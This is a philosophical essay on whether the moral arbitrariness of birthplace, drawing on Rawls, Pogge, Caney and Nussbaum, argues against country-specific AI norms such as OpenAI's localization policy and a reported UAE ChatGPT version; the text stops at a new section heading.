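# The moral arbitrariness of nationality and culture as an argument against group-specific AI norms

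## The argument and the AI norms it is aimed at

The argument from moral arbitrariness starts from the fact that nobody chooses their birthplace or the culture they grow up in. Cosmopolitan philosophers, who hold that every person has the same claim to moral concern whatever their country, infer that these accidents should not determine what others owe a person. They developed the argument mainly to criticise global inequality, since a child's country of birth largely determines their schooling, medicine and income. The argument also seems relevant to AI companies, which have begun to adapt their chatbots to particular countries. Some governments want them to adapt the chatbots' values as well as their language. If nationality is an accident of birth, perhaps it should make no difference to how an AI assistant behaves towards someone. Whether that follows depends a good deal on the kind of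 difference.

### OpenAI's localization policy and the UAE

On 6 February 2026, OpenAI published a policy on localization, which means adapting an AI system to the language, law or culture of a place. The policy is part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme the company launched in May 2025 to spread what it called "democratic AI". The programme offered partner countries a customized ChatGPT for their citizens (OpenAI, 2025). In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI says it is localizing its systems because only a few countries can develop frontier models themselves, and governments elsewhere have asked for systems that do more than translate into their language. A pilot with students in Estonia, built around local curricula and teaching methods, was already running.

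In every deployment, the policy prohibits using OpenAI's models to enable persecution, mass surveillance or other severe harms, to manipulate people, or to erode participation in civic processes. In products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, the policy also lets localization change the wording and tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, the response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. It must also flag anything added. Elsewhere in the policy, OpenAI describes locally relevant AI as "reflecting cultural norms and values", which would be hard to do through tone alone.

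On the same day, the news site Semafor published *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), which reported that OpenAI was working on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI officials told Semafor that they were designing this version for the country's government to use. Unnamed sources gave the more contentious details. They described a chatbot tuned to the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions, and one person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That hope is plausible, since the chairman of the partner firm, G42, is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser. But this is one person's account of what a client wanted while the details were under negotiation, not evidence that OpenAI agreed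 to build it.

Albergotti also reported that the ordinary global ChatGPT would stay available in the UAE, restricting only content that Emirati law prohibits and notifying the user when it does so. This fits the published policy, but it is less clear whether the government version does. The promise about the balance of facts covers what OpenAI provides directly to consumers. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) encouraged outside developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles, but did not require them to. A chatbot for civil servants or schools may well fall outside the promise.

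OpenAI's limit on localization has very probably survived the 2026 revision of the Model Spec. The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, from "root" rules, which bind everyone, down to "guidelines", which context alone can override. In the October 2025 version, localization could never override anything above the guideline level, except for legal compliance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, describes a reorganization of the document around five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, honesty with openness, support for people's own agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports that the "red-line principles" are unchanged and that the chain of command is fundamentally unchanged. The limit on localization is one of those red-line principles.

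It is less certain what the limit protects, because that depends on which rules rank above a guideline, and OpenAI revises those rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 2026 revision that dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and the limits of models' abilities. The October revision is closer to the present subject because it added a default on following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Such a default might amount to ordinary tact, but it might also let the norms of a local majority influence what the assistant tells people. Much would depend on who decides which norms are relevant.

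Four days after the reorganization, Abu Dhabi entities signed four agreements with OpenAI. The state news agency's account, which appears in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), does not mention a localized ChatGPT or content limits, so the agreements neither confirm nor refute the February report. One project puts government regulations into machine-readable form so that AI can help officials check applications for permits and certificates, beginning with food imports. Officials keep the final decision, and each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes another agreement, a five-year one that will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools across the UAE. In these settings, a pupil or permit applicant cannot switch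 to another assistant as easily as a person using an app on their phone.

### Five kinds of group-specific norm

A rule of AI behaviour is group-specific if it applies to users because they belong to a nation or culture. Five kinds of these rules are worth distinguishing, because they have little in common and a strong argument against one can be silly when applied to another.

**Language and manners** include dialect, accent, forms of address and how blunt an answer should be. Few people object to an assistant that speaks Emirati Arabic well, and much of the demand for localization is for this kind of adaptation. According to Gulf Times' *AI and cultural identity* (2026), Qatar's state-backed effort to build AI around the Arabic language and national identity has run into a shortage of Arabic training data. A general-purpose model trained on too little Arabic is likely to serve Arabic speakers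 worse, and adapting it corrects a disadvantage they did nothing to cause.

**Local facts and law** are just as hard to object to. In an example from OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, the assistant gives a user in the United States who mentions suicide the number of the American crisis line, 988. For users elsewhere, it should ideally offer resources for their own location. The Abu Dhabi permit project is another example, since food shipped into Abu Dhabi has to meet the import rules that apply there, and treating everyone alike doesn't require checking it against another country's rules.

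The problems begin with **withheld content**, where a local rule stops the model from giving an answer it could give. Albergotti imagines a country that prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights gets a message that the request violates the law. The notice that OpenAI promises helps, since a user who knows that something is missing can look elsewhere. But the model still doesn't provide the answer, and the people who most need it may be the ones legislators wrote the law against.

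**Contested moral advice** is advice on questions where decent people disagree, such as euthanasia, or whether a grown daughter may leave home against her parents' wishes. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the assistant should generally set out the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. The exception is that it should call fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery, wrong. This rule is the same for all users, though the assistant will mention different laws to different people. Under a group-specific rule, the assistant would give each user the answer that prevails in their country.

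The last kind is the **balance of facts presented**, meaning which facts an answer includes, in what order, and with how much weight. OpenAI illustrates it with a question about Tiananmen Square. Refusing to answer counts as a violation, and so does a fluent reply about the square's history and cultural heritage that leaves out the killings of 1989. The fluent reply seems worse for the user, because nothing in it shows that anything is missing. If Semafor's source was right, what the UAE hoped for belongs to this kind, and OpenAI has ruled it out for consumer ChatGPT.

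These kinds overlap. A history curriculum, for example, is a local fact but also a selection of facts, and a patriotic one can be heavily slanted without stating anything false. Most localized rules depend on where a person is or which product they are using, and only indirectly on where they come from. A tourist in Dubai would presumably get the same restricted answers as an Emirati. Most people live in the country where they were born, so the difference seldom matters in practice, but it matters to an argument whose first premise is about what people did not choose.

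### The argument in five steps

Applied to AI assistants, the argument runs like this:

1. People do not choose their birthplace or the culture of their upbringing.
2. Traits that people did not choose should not decide how others treat them.
3. The norms that an AI assistant follows are part of how others treat the people who use it.
4. So those norms should not vary by nation or culture.
5. So AI assistants should follow one person-centred standard, justified by what it does for individuals and owed to each of them regardless of group.

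Step 1 is almost undeniable. Nobody chooses the nationality or culture they are born into, and leaving it is often expensive or impossible. Some adults do emigrate, convert or change citizenship, and someone who moved to Abu Dhabi for work has chosen to live under its laws in a way that someone born there has not.

Philosophically, the argument depends mainly on step 2. Writers often express this step by calling nationality "morally arbitrary", which can mean either that nobody chose the trait or that it ought not to count. Two traditions, covered in the next two sections, try to derive a conclusion about treatment from the lack of choice. Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own. Much of this view builds on the work of John Rawls, and Thomas Pogge and Simon Caney extended the reasoning across national borders.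 The Kantian tradition, represented here mainly by Martha Nussbaum, begins instead from the equal dignity of persons. The inference faces two objections, each discussed in its own section. The first is that an unchosen trait can still be relevant to a decision, and the second is that shared citizenship creates duties between fellow citizens that they do not have towards everyone else.

AI companies already accept something close to step 2. The October 2025 Model Spec contains a root-level fairness rule. In its example, two students, Mike and Maria, submit the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem and must get the same score. The rule forbids the assistant to show preference based on demographic details "unless legally or contextually required", and OpenAI gives age restrictions as an example of this exception. Since people don't choose their age either, lack of choice alone cannot be what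 makes the rule attractive.

Step 3 is the new premise, and the cosmopolitan authors do not directly support it. They wrote about justice between people and the institutions through which people affect one another, including the distribution of income, the reach of human rights, what rich countries owe to poor ones, and what schools should teach about foreigners. They did not write about AI assistants, so anyone who applies their conclusions to a chatbot's rules has to show that those rules fall within the subjects they were discussing.

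There is a decent case that group-specific AI norms are a way of treating people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that users should be able to find out why AI "is treating them the way it is" and to challenge any unfairness. The premise also does not require software to be a moral agent. If a company or a ministry decides that users in one country will get a less complete account of their own government, it is treating those users in a certain way, through the assistant. The natural reply is that a chatbot is a product, and that a firm which sells different products in different countries wrongs nobody. This is fairly convincing for accents and tone, but much less so for an assistant that a school provides to its pupils or that a permit office uses to handle applications. Step 3 also raises the factual question of whether current models answer people differently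 according to their language or nationality. Researchers have measured this, and a separate section covers their results.

Someone who accepts the first three steps can still resist step 4. "Give every user the emergency number for the place where they are" is one rule that produces different answers in different countries, and it is not obvious that a cosmopolitan should object to that variation. This leaves open when equal treatment requires identical answers and when it requires different ones. A sharper objection treats the unchosen character of culture, from step 1, as a reason for some group-specific norms. Nobody chooses a mother tongue, so it is unfair for a child to get a worse assistant because of hers, and fairness may require rules made for her language group. The section on culture develops this objection, which may be the most awkward one for the argument because it relies on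 so little that a cosmopolitan would deny.

### From "the same for everyone" to "centred on persons"

Step 5 adds something to step 4, though it looks like a restatement. Suppose a company's assistant gave every user on earth the political line of a single monarchy. Its norms would not vary by nation or culture, so they would satisfy step 4. The assistant would still be objectionable, because its rules would serve a ruling family rather than its users. To rule it out, the argument needs a further premise about whose interests count.

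Moral cosmopolitanism is the view that individual persons are the ultimate units of moral concern, and that they all count equally, wherever they live. A moral cosmopolitan can care about nations, languages and religious communities, but only because of what these do for the people who live in or alongside them. On this view, lessons adapted to Estonian schools are good if they are good for Estonian pupils, and nothing further is owed to Estonia or to the Estonian language itself. The view is about who matters and how much. It does not entail a world government, and people who accept it disagree widely about which institutions would put it into practice.

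Under moral cosmopolitanism, a country-specific norm for an assistant can be justified by the needs of people in that country, but not by local custom alone. Many national norms would easily meet this standard, such as referring users to local crisis lines. A rule that protects a government's reputation would meet it only if the rule benefited the individuals living under that government in some way, including those who dislike it.

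The word "one" in step 5 can mean either a uniform code or a universal floor. A uniform code is a single complete set of AI norms that doesn't vary by place or culture. A universal floor is a minimum that an AI system must meet for every user, with variation allowed above it. The two differ most clearly over contested moral advice. Under a uniform code, an assistant would follow the same rule in Oslo and Riyadh when advising the daughter who wants to leave home. Under a floor, it might lean towards family obligation in one place and independence in the other, as long as it never misled her about her legal rights or withheld help if she was in danger.

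OpenAI's arrangement is closer to a minimum standard. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a fairly small set of rules that nobody outside the company can override, plus a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change. The minimum is unusual, though, because the exception for local law lets a legislature lower part of it for people within its borders.

Step 4 as it stands excludes all variation by nation or culture, so it supports a uniform code. A floor requires only that some norms be the same for everyone. This weaker claim is easier to defend because the earlier steps have less to prove. But a cosmopolitan who argues only for a floor has to say which norms belong in it, and the fact that nobody chose their birthplace does not determine that. The report discusses proposals for which norms to include, from human rights law and elsewhere, near the end, after examining how much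 of step 2 is defensible.

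## Birthplace as bad luck: Rawls, Pogge and Caney

Nobody chooses where they are born, and the best-known moral argument from this treats birthplace as a matter of luck. The idea comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who was writing about justice within one society and never accepted the global version his readers developed from it.

### Rawls on class and talent

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) asks which principles should govern the "basic structure" of a society. By this he means how its major institutions, such as the constitution, markets and the family, distribute rights, duties and advantages. He answers with a thought experiment in which people choose the principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, their talents or what they want out of life. They can't rig the rules for their own benefit because they don't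 know which rules would benefit them. Rawls argues that they would choose equal basic liberties and want good positions to be open to everyone on fair terms. He thinks they would also choose the difference principle, which allows inequalities of income and authority only if these do as much as possible for the people at the bottom.

Rawls introduces moral arbitrariness while preparing the reader for the difference principle. If a society opens all careers to everyone by law and leaves the rest to the market, a child's prospects will still depend heavily on the parents' class, which seems unfair. If the society also evens out schooling, until children with the same ability and ambition have the same prospects whatever their class, incomes will depend on talent. But nobody earned their talent either, and Rawls describes the outcome of this "natural lottery" as "arbitrary from a moral perspective".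 Someone who objects to the influence of class therefore has no good reason to accept the influence of talent.

Rawls puts less weight on this reasoning than many of his readers do. He says that it is not, strictly speaking, an argument for his principles, because in his theory such arguments must rest on what people would agree to behind the veil. He also denies that the distribution of talents is unjust, or that it is unjust for people to be born into a particular position. These are "simply natural facts", and only the way institutions deal with them can be unjust. A caste society is unjust because it makes birth the condition of entry to a privileged class. A society that pays surgeons well may be just, if the pay brings the worst off benefits they would not otherwise get. So when Rawls calls a trait morally arbitrary, he does not mean that it should make no difference to anyone's life.

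Rawls's passage on unequal basic rights is closer to the subject of AI norms than anything he writes about income. He considers societies that assign these rights by fixed characteristics, such as sex, race and culture. He holds that such an inequality is justified only if it benefits the group with fewer rights and is acceptable from that group's standpoint, which he thinks seldom happens. The same test could be applied to a group-specific AI norm, though Rawls had in mind groups within one society and did not apply it between countries.

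### Why Rawls stopped at the border

Rawls knew that people are born into a particular society as well as a particular class, but he treated the two very differently. Caney (2005), in *Justice Beyond Borders*, describes how Rawls handles international affairs with a second imaginary contract, between representatives of states who don't know which state they represent. They choose principles such as self-determination, self-defence and the keeping of treaties, along with some limits on how to fight wars, but no principle for redistributing wealth.

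In *The Law of Peoples*, published 28 years after the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls added a list of human rights, including a right to subsistence, and a duty to help societies whose circumstances prevent them from governing themselves decently. Butt points out in *Global Equality of Opportunity as an Institutional Standard of Distributive Justice* that this duty ends once the society can manage for itself, however large the remaining gap in wealth.

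Rawls had two reasons for stopping there. In the earlier book, he applies principles of distributive justice among people who share a scheme of cooperation, and he treats states as more or less self-contained schemes. In the later book, he appeals to toleration. He thinks liberal societies should not impose their egalitarian values on societies that are not liberal but are decent enough to deserve respect. A government that wants a chatbot with local values could make much the same case. Caney replies that peoples are never homogeneous, so an arrangement a people accepts may still be unfair to individuals and minorities within it. This seems right to me as a warning about who speaks for a people, but it doesn't show that every local arrangement is unfair.

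### Beitz and Pogge

Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), kept Rawls's method but did not confine distributive justice within national borders. He first accepts the contract between states and asks what the representatives would agree to about natural resources. Kuwaitis did nothing to put oil under Kuwait. Representatives who did not know whether their own country had oil would want some redistribution, so that every society had a fair chance of meeting its members' needs. According to Schemmel's *On The Usefulness Of Luck Egalitarian Arguments For Global Justice*, Beitz thought this case was easier than Rawls's case about talent because talents, unlike oilfields, are arguably part of the self.

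Beitz's second argument is more ambitious. Trade and investment already tie countries together, so by Rawls's own standard there is a global scheme of cooperation. The contract should therefore include everyone in the world, and they would choose a global difference principle. Brian Barry objected that world trade is not cooperation for mutual advantage. But Beitz claimed only that justice applies wherever social activity creates benefits or burdens that would not otherwise exist. On this view, a poor country can be part of the scheme even if all it gets is "exacerbated class divisions and Coca-Cola factories".

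Thomas Pogge made a similar argument in *Realizing Rawls* (1989). According to Superson's *Thomas Pogge's Rawlsian Revival* (2010), the third part of the book argues that Rawls's principles should govern the entire world. Pogge calls nationality "just one further deep contingency", like race, sex and social class. People have it from birth and can seldom do much about it. If Rawls requires a justification when institutions turn the other contingencies into unequal prospects, Pogge sees no reason for him to exempt nationality.

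Pogge's argument works well against Rawls, but less well against someone who never agreed with Rawls that class and talent are morally arbitrary. It also depends on institutions. For Pogge, people have a duty not to uphold unjust social arrangements, and nationality raises a question of justice because shared global rules turn it into an advantage or a disadvantage. If two countries had no contact, the richer one would owe the poorer one nothing under this duty.

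Caney finds that hard to accept. He imagines two economic systems that know of each other but never interact, one rich and one very poor, and two people with identical abilities and needs, one in each. The person in the rich system gets far more only because she was born there. If birthplace is arbitrary, so is being born into one trading system rather than another. Beitz came to agree, and by 1983 he was basing his global contract on two capacities that people have everywhere: a sense of justice, and the ability to form and revise their own idea of a good life.

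Schemmel uses almost the same example to reach the opposite conclusion. In his version, explorers discover a poor tribe that has lived in complete isolation for centuries. He concedes that the tribe's members unfairly have fewer opportunities, but says this is not obviously unjust, since nobody has treated them in any way. Intuition alone probably won't settle the disagreement. The disagreement matters little for AI assistants, though, because a company that offers a chatbot in a country is already dealing with the people there.

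### Caney's global equality of opportunity

Luck egalitarianism makes the appeal to luck explicit. Elizabeth Anderson, one of its critics, coined the name in 1999 (Knight 2013, *Luck Egalitarianism*). The view's central distinction, between option luck and brute luck, comes from Ronald Dworkin. Option luck is the outcome of a deliberate gamble, as when someone buys shares and they rise. Brute luck is the outcome of risks that nobody took deliberately, such as being hit by a meteorite. On the standard version of the view, justice requires society to correct for brute luck but not for option luck. Being born in a poor country is a very clear case of bad brute luck.

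Philosophers disagree about whether Rawls was an early luck egalitarian. *Luck, institutions, and global distributive justice* (Tan, 2011) defends a global version of luck egalitarianism but says that Rawls did not hold the view. On Tan's reading, the difference principle expresses the fair terms that citizens of a democracy owe one another, which would explain why Rawls refused to extend it abroad.

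Simon Caney's version is the clearest for present purposes. Caney (2001), in *Cosmopolitan justice and equalizing opportunities*, defends a principle of global equality of opportunity, and the reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. It is unfair if someone has worse chances in life because of class, social status or ethnicity.
2. This is unfair because people should not face worse opportunities on account of the community they come from.
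3. Nations and states are also communities that people come from.
4. So it is unfair if someone has worse opportunities because of their nationality or citizenship.

Most people in liberal societies accept the first premise, and the third is hard to deny. The argument depends mostly on the second, which offers one explanation of what is wrong with racial and class disadvantage. There are others. Perhaps racial exclusion is wrong because it treats people with contempt, and class disadvantage is wrong because citizens who maintain the same institutions owe each other fair terms. Neither explanation automatically applies to the gap between Canada and Bangladesh. Thomas Nagel grants that being born in a poor country is just as arbitrary as being born into a poor family, but still rejects the cosmopolitan conclusion. David Miller suspects that the word "arbitrary" changes its meaning during the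 argument, a charge that a later section examines.

Still, the analogy has force. Joseph Carens, whom Butt quotes, compares citizenship of a rich country to noble birth in the Middle Ages. In *Justice Beyond Borders*, Caney uses the British phrase "postcode lottery", which people use to complain that someone gets worse health care or schooling because of the district they live in. Anyone who makes that complaint about two districts of England needs to explain why it doesn't also apply to two countries.

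### The child in Mozambique and the banker's child

Darrel Moellendorf writes in *Cosmopolitan Justice* (2002) that under global equality of opportunity, for example, a child from a Mozambican village would be statistically as likely to become a senior Swiss banker as the child of one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty of every thousand talented and ambitious children of Swiss bank executives become Swiss bank executives themselves. Moellendorf's standard would then require that twenty of every thousand equally talented and ambitious children from rural Mozambique do the same. Miller (2005), in *Against Global Egalitarianism*, argues that this standard is too demanding because it would require unlimited migration, and even then the Mozambican children would be less fluent in German, French or Italian. He suggests that a sensible egalitarian would ask for equivalent opportunities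 instead of identical ones. That standard would be met if twenty of every thousand of the Mozambican children came to run a bank somewhere, perhaps in Mozambique, with the same salary and benefits.

Caney proposes a still looser measure, under which people of equal ability and motivation should have equal chances of reaching an equal number of "positions of a commensurate standard of living". A Mozambican child with the same chance of becoming a well-paid engineer as an equally able and motivated child elsewhere could not complain of having less chance of becoming a banker. Miller objects that this measure is too narrow, because it counts only jobs, and too vague, because "standard of living" could mean salary or almost everything that makes a life go well. On the wider meaning, comparing standards of living requires weighing schools against beaches across cultures that value them differently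 (see the section on identical answers).

The phrase "equal ability and motivation" raises a further difficulty. Miller notes that children in rural Mozambique may not be taught to aspire to run a bank, but sets the point aside. Yet ambition depends partly on upbringing, and Rawls observes that even the willingness to make an effort depends on "happy family and social circumstances". If the principle compares only equally ambitious children, it ignores one of the main ways birthplace affects a life. Equalizing ambition too would require interfering with what parents and communities teach children to want. I don't think luck egalitarians can easily resolve this dilemma, which matters here because culture influences people largely through what they come to want.

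### Caney's second argument: rights and the reasons for them

*Justice Beyond Borders* also contains an argument that is easy to confuse with the one about opportunity. Caney claims that the standard justifications of domestic civil and political rights imply that everyone in the world has these same rights. He calls this a claim about scope, meaning who has the rights.

Caney takes one of his examples from John Stuart Mill, who argued that citizens of a liberal state should be free to run their own lives partly because individuals usually judge their own interests better than officials do, and care about those interests more. This is as true of foreigners as of citizens, so it is inconsistent to give this reason for a right and then grant the right only to compatriots. Caney finds the same pattern in three other families of argument, which appeal to what people could reasonably agree to,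 to the presuppositions of moral language, and to respect for persons. He has doubts about all three as they stand and relies mainly on arguments from well-being like Mill's, but his point about scope doesn't depend on which kind of argument is best.

Caney's second argument does not depend on luck. If everyone picked a nationality at eighteen, fully informed and at no cost, nationality would be a choice, and the luck argument would hardly apply to the disadvantages that came with it. Caney's second argument would still hold, because people who had chosen their country would still be good judges of their own interests. Similarly, a luck egalitarian may have to say that the worker who moves to Abu Dhabi has a weaker complaint about local restrictions than someone born there, at least if she had decent alternatives. On the scope argument, their complaints are equally strong.

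The argument also bears more directly on rules of conduct, because civil and political rights concern what others may do to a person, such as silencing her or punishing her for her beliefs, whereas equality of opportunity concerns how her prospects compare with another's. Withholding an answer or slanting the facts is at least the same kind of act. OpenAI, for example, promises not to let localization change the balance of facts in consumer ChatGPT. If the reason is that people need an accurate picture to make up their own minds, it applies equally to pupils in Abu Dhabi who use a version supplied by their school.

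OpenAI could reply that the school's version is a different kind of product, for which the school is responsible. Caney's method allows this kind of reply, because he accepts that different rights may apply in different settings if someone can identify a morally relevant difference between them. Some rights are also local. A Norwegian's right to vote in Norway comes from her membership of that political community, and a Kenyan doesn't acquire it by being human.

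Caney also acknowledges that the argument does not determine the precise content of the universal rights or who has the duty to protect them. Because it relies on consistency, it applies only to people who already accept that somebody has the right in question. A government that restricts its own citizens' speech can consistently ask for a chatbot that does the same. A critic of that government has to defend the right itself, for instance with Mill's argument.

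### What "luck" means

It is doubtful that birth is a lottery, though the word "luck" suggests one. A lottery needs someone who exists before the draw and could have drawn a different ticket. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that a person could not have had different biological parents. If he is right, a child born to a banker in Zurich would have been someone other than the Mozambican girl, so she did not lose a draw that she might have won.

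The puzzle is narrower than it first seems, because she could have had a different birthplace or upbringing, though not a different ancestry. Her parents could have moved to Zurich before she was born, which would have changed her birthplace but not her parentage. A Swiss family could have adopted her as a baby, and she would have grown up in a different culture.

More importantly, the argument doesn't need a lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* distinguishes several meanings of "luck", and none of the main ones requires that things could have gone differently for the same person. In one sense, something is luck for a person if she isn't morally responsible for it, perhaps because she didn't control it or because it didn't result from her choice. In another, it is luck if she doesn't deserve it. Being born in rural Mozambique is luck in all these senses,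 even if she couldn't have been anyone else. Rawls's veil of ignorance doesn't need a lottery either, since someone behind the veil doesn't know which person she is, and this doesn't imply that she could have been someone else.

Giving up the idea of a lottery weakens the argument's emotional pull, much of which comes from the thought "that could have been me". Without that thought, calling birthplace a matter of luck means little more than that people are not responsible for where they were born, which was already the first step of the argument. The claim that it is unfair to leave unchosen disadvantages uncorrected needs separate support, such as a prior belief in equality.

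One refinement treats culture differently from birthplace. Most people don't choose their religion, but it would be odd for a believer to ask for compensation because her faith makes her feel guilty. G. A. Cohen's explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that she would not give up those feelings if she could, so they are not bad luck for her. Many people would feel the same way about their language or their family's customs, but few would about growing up without a school. On Cohen's account, a culture that someone endorses may not be a misfortune, even though she never chose it. This reasoning covers only burdens that are part of the commitment. If an assistant gave her worse medical advice because of her religion, that would be something other people had done to her, and her endorsement of her faith would not excuse it.

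### What the argument distributes

Luck egalitarians disagree about what justice should equalize. Dworkin's answer is resources, Richard Arneson's is opportunity for welfare, and Cohen's is access to advantage, which includes both. Caney's principle concerns opportunities, and his scope argument concerns rights. None of these is a theory of how to talk to people. Tan explicitly limits the luck principle to distributive justice. He does this to answer the objection that luck egalitarians would abandon a reckless driver at the roadside. Other duties, such as meeting basic needs, can still apply. The same limit means that the principle can't determine how an assistant should discuss euthanasia.

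Some AI norms do affect the goods on these lists. Suppose AI tutors come to matter for getting into university and work much better in German than in Makhuwa, which many people in rural Mozambique speak. The child in Moellendorf's example would then have worse opportunities because of where she grew up. If a good assistant is a significant educational resource, this would violate Caney's principle as it stands. The remedy would be better support for Makhuwa, which is a form of localization.

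Applying the luck argument to other norms requires showing that a difference leaves someone worse off, because the argument is comparative. An assistant that is blunt in Amsterdam and tactful in Tokyo may serve users in both cities equally well. With contested moral advice, one would first have to show that users in one country were getting worse advice, and the fact that birthplace is a matter of luck doesn't help show that. The argument applies more easily to withheld content, since a user who can't get an answer is usually worse off than one who can.

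Even there, equality alone is not enough, because a company could remove the inequality between censored and uncensored users by censoring everyone. To rule this out, the argument also needs a claim about what every user is owed, and Caney's argument about rights is a more promising basis for that claim than any argument about luck.

Anyone making this argument would also have to specify who has the duty. Rawls's principles apply to the major institutions of a society, and a chatbot probably counts as part of such an institution only where schools or government offices depend on it.

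## Equal dignity regardless of origin: Kant and Nussbaum

Under the luck argument, a wrong occurs only when someone is worse off than someone else. Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy supports a different argument, based on people's standing rather than their circumstances. Kant held that persons have dignity because they can reason and make moral choices. People born in any country can do this, so nobody counts for less because of where they come from.

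### Persons and things

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguishes persons from things. A thing has value only because someone wants it or can use it. A person, by which he means any being with reason, is an "end in itself" and has value whether or not anyone has a use for them. He later adds that things have a price, meaning that an equivalent can replace them, while persons have a dignity because they have no equivalent.

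Kant derives from this what philosophers call the formula of humanity, which requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". The word "merely" matters because people often use one another without doing wrong. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, but the driver agreed to the job and gets paid for it. Kant's example of wrongful use is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he won't keep. The lender can't agree to what is really happening, because the trick works only if he doesn't know about it.

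The argument for equal standing is then short:

1. Persons have dignity because they can reason and choose morally.
2. Whether someone has this capacity does not depend on their birthplace.
3. So a person's birthplace can neither raise nor lower their dignity.

Kantians usually read step 1 as saying that dignity depends on having the capacity to reason, however well someone uses it, so people who reason better don't have more dignity. The theory has more trouble explaining the dignity of infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. But that problem is the same in every country, so it doesn't support ranking people by nationality.

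Even Kant did not apply step 2 consistently, though it looks too obvious to need defending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002), he defended European colonialism until the mid-1790s and thought to the end of his life that women fell short of men in ways that matter morally. The encyclopedia attributes such failures to too little cosmopolitanism rather than too much, since the principle itself can be used to expose them. This is fair, but the failures are still a warning that someone can sincerely believe all rational beings are equal and still rank people, by doubting that some group reasons as well as his own. A ministry that ordered a simplified national history for its chatbot because it thought its citizens could not cope with the full one would be making this kind of judgement.

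That people don't choose their birthplace is not a premise of Kant's argument for equal dignity. The argument would also fit badly with a general rule that unchosen traits should never count, because Kant bases a person's whole standing on the ability to reason, which nobody chooses either.

### The right to visit

Kant's theory of what countries owe to foreigners demands much less than his talk of dignity might suggest. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he proposes a "cosmopolitan right" that people have as citizens of the earth. As Meckstroth points out in *Hospitality, or Kant's Critique of Cosmopolitanism and Human Rights*, Kant limited it to a single right, hospitality, and scholars still disagree about what it includes.

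Kant holds, roughly, that a foreigner who arrives peacefully has a right not to be treated as an enemy. He may offer to trade or ask to join the society, but the inhabitants may send him away unless this would be fatal to him. He has no right to be taken in as a guest without a special agreement. Kant's reason is that the earth's surface is finite and originally belonged to everyone in common, so people can't avoid each other forever and must put up with each other.

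The right protects hosts as much as visitors. Kant attacks the European trading nations for treating a visit as a conquest and for behaving, in America and elsewhere, as if the people already living there didn't exist. He thinks China and Japan were wise to keep such visitors out or restrict them.

For Kant, equal dignity is compatible with unequal legal rights. A country can refuse someone residence without treating him as having less dignity than its citizens. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant in a government office could tell a visitor that only residents qualify for a benefit, but it could not treat his questions as suspect because of his nationality.

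### Nussbaum's essay of 1994

In *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism*, Nussbaum (1994) applied these ideas to schools. The philosopher Richard Rorty had urged Americans, especially those on the left, to value national pride. Nussbaum replied that American children should learn that they are above all citizens of a world of human beings, and that they happen to live in the United States.

The essay contains one of the best-known statements of the idea that birthplace is arbitrary: "The accident of where one is born is just that, an accident". The luck argument starts from the same idea and asks who has done badly out of the accident. Nussbaum is instead explaining the views of the Stoics, an ancient school of philosophers who concluded that differences of nationality, class or even gender should not be barriers between people, and that everyone should give their first allegiance to reason and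 moral capacity, wherever these occur. She regards the Stoic citizen of the world as the source of Kant's "kingdom of ends", an imagined community in which all persons live under moral laws they give themselves.

Nussbaum makes a stronger claim about nationality through Rabindranath Tagore's novel *The Home and the World*, in which an Indian landlord supports his country's cause but refuses to worship the nation. In her view, someone who says "I am an Indian first, a citizen of the world second" is defining himself by a "morally irrelevant characteristic". She asks what will then stop him from saying he is a Hindu first and an Indian second, or an upper-caste landlord before he is a Hindu.

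The prediction that patriotism leads to sectarianism is open to doubt, since plenty of patriots never become sectarians. The argument works better as a challenge to patriots who tell their neighbours to put nation above caste, because they need to explain why the nation deserves priority. If their reason is that caste is only an accident of birth, the same reason counts against the nation.

Nussbaum applies the same reasoning to borders. Defenders of shared national values want Americans to respect each other across differences of race, class and gender. To justify this, she says, they have to appeal to basic features of personhood. People outside the country have those features too, so respect based on them can't stop at the border. She asks why Americans should think of people from China as their fellows when they live in the United States but not when they live in China.

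According to one reply in the Boston Review, which published the essay, the American founders would have answered Nussbaum's question about the Chinese by saying that immigrants become fellows by swearing allegiance to the republic's universal principles. This does distinguish immigrants from foreigners, but it could at most explain why citizens owe each other something extra, not why they should respect foreigners any less. It also fits immigrants better than people born in the country, most of whom never had to swear anything to become citizens.

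### Special care for one's own

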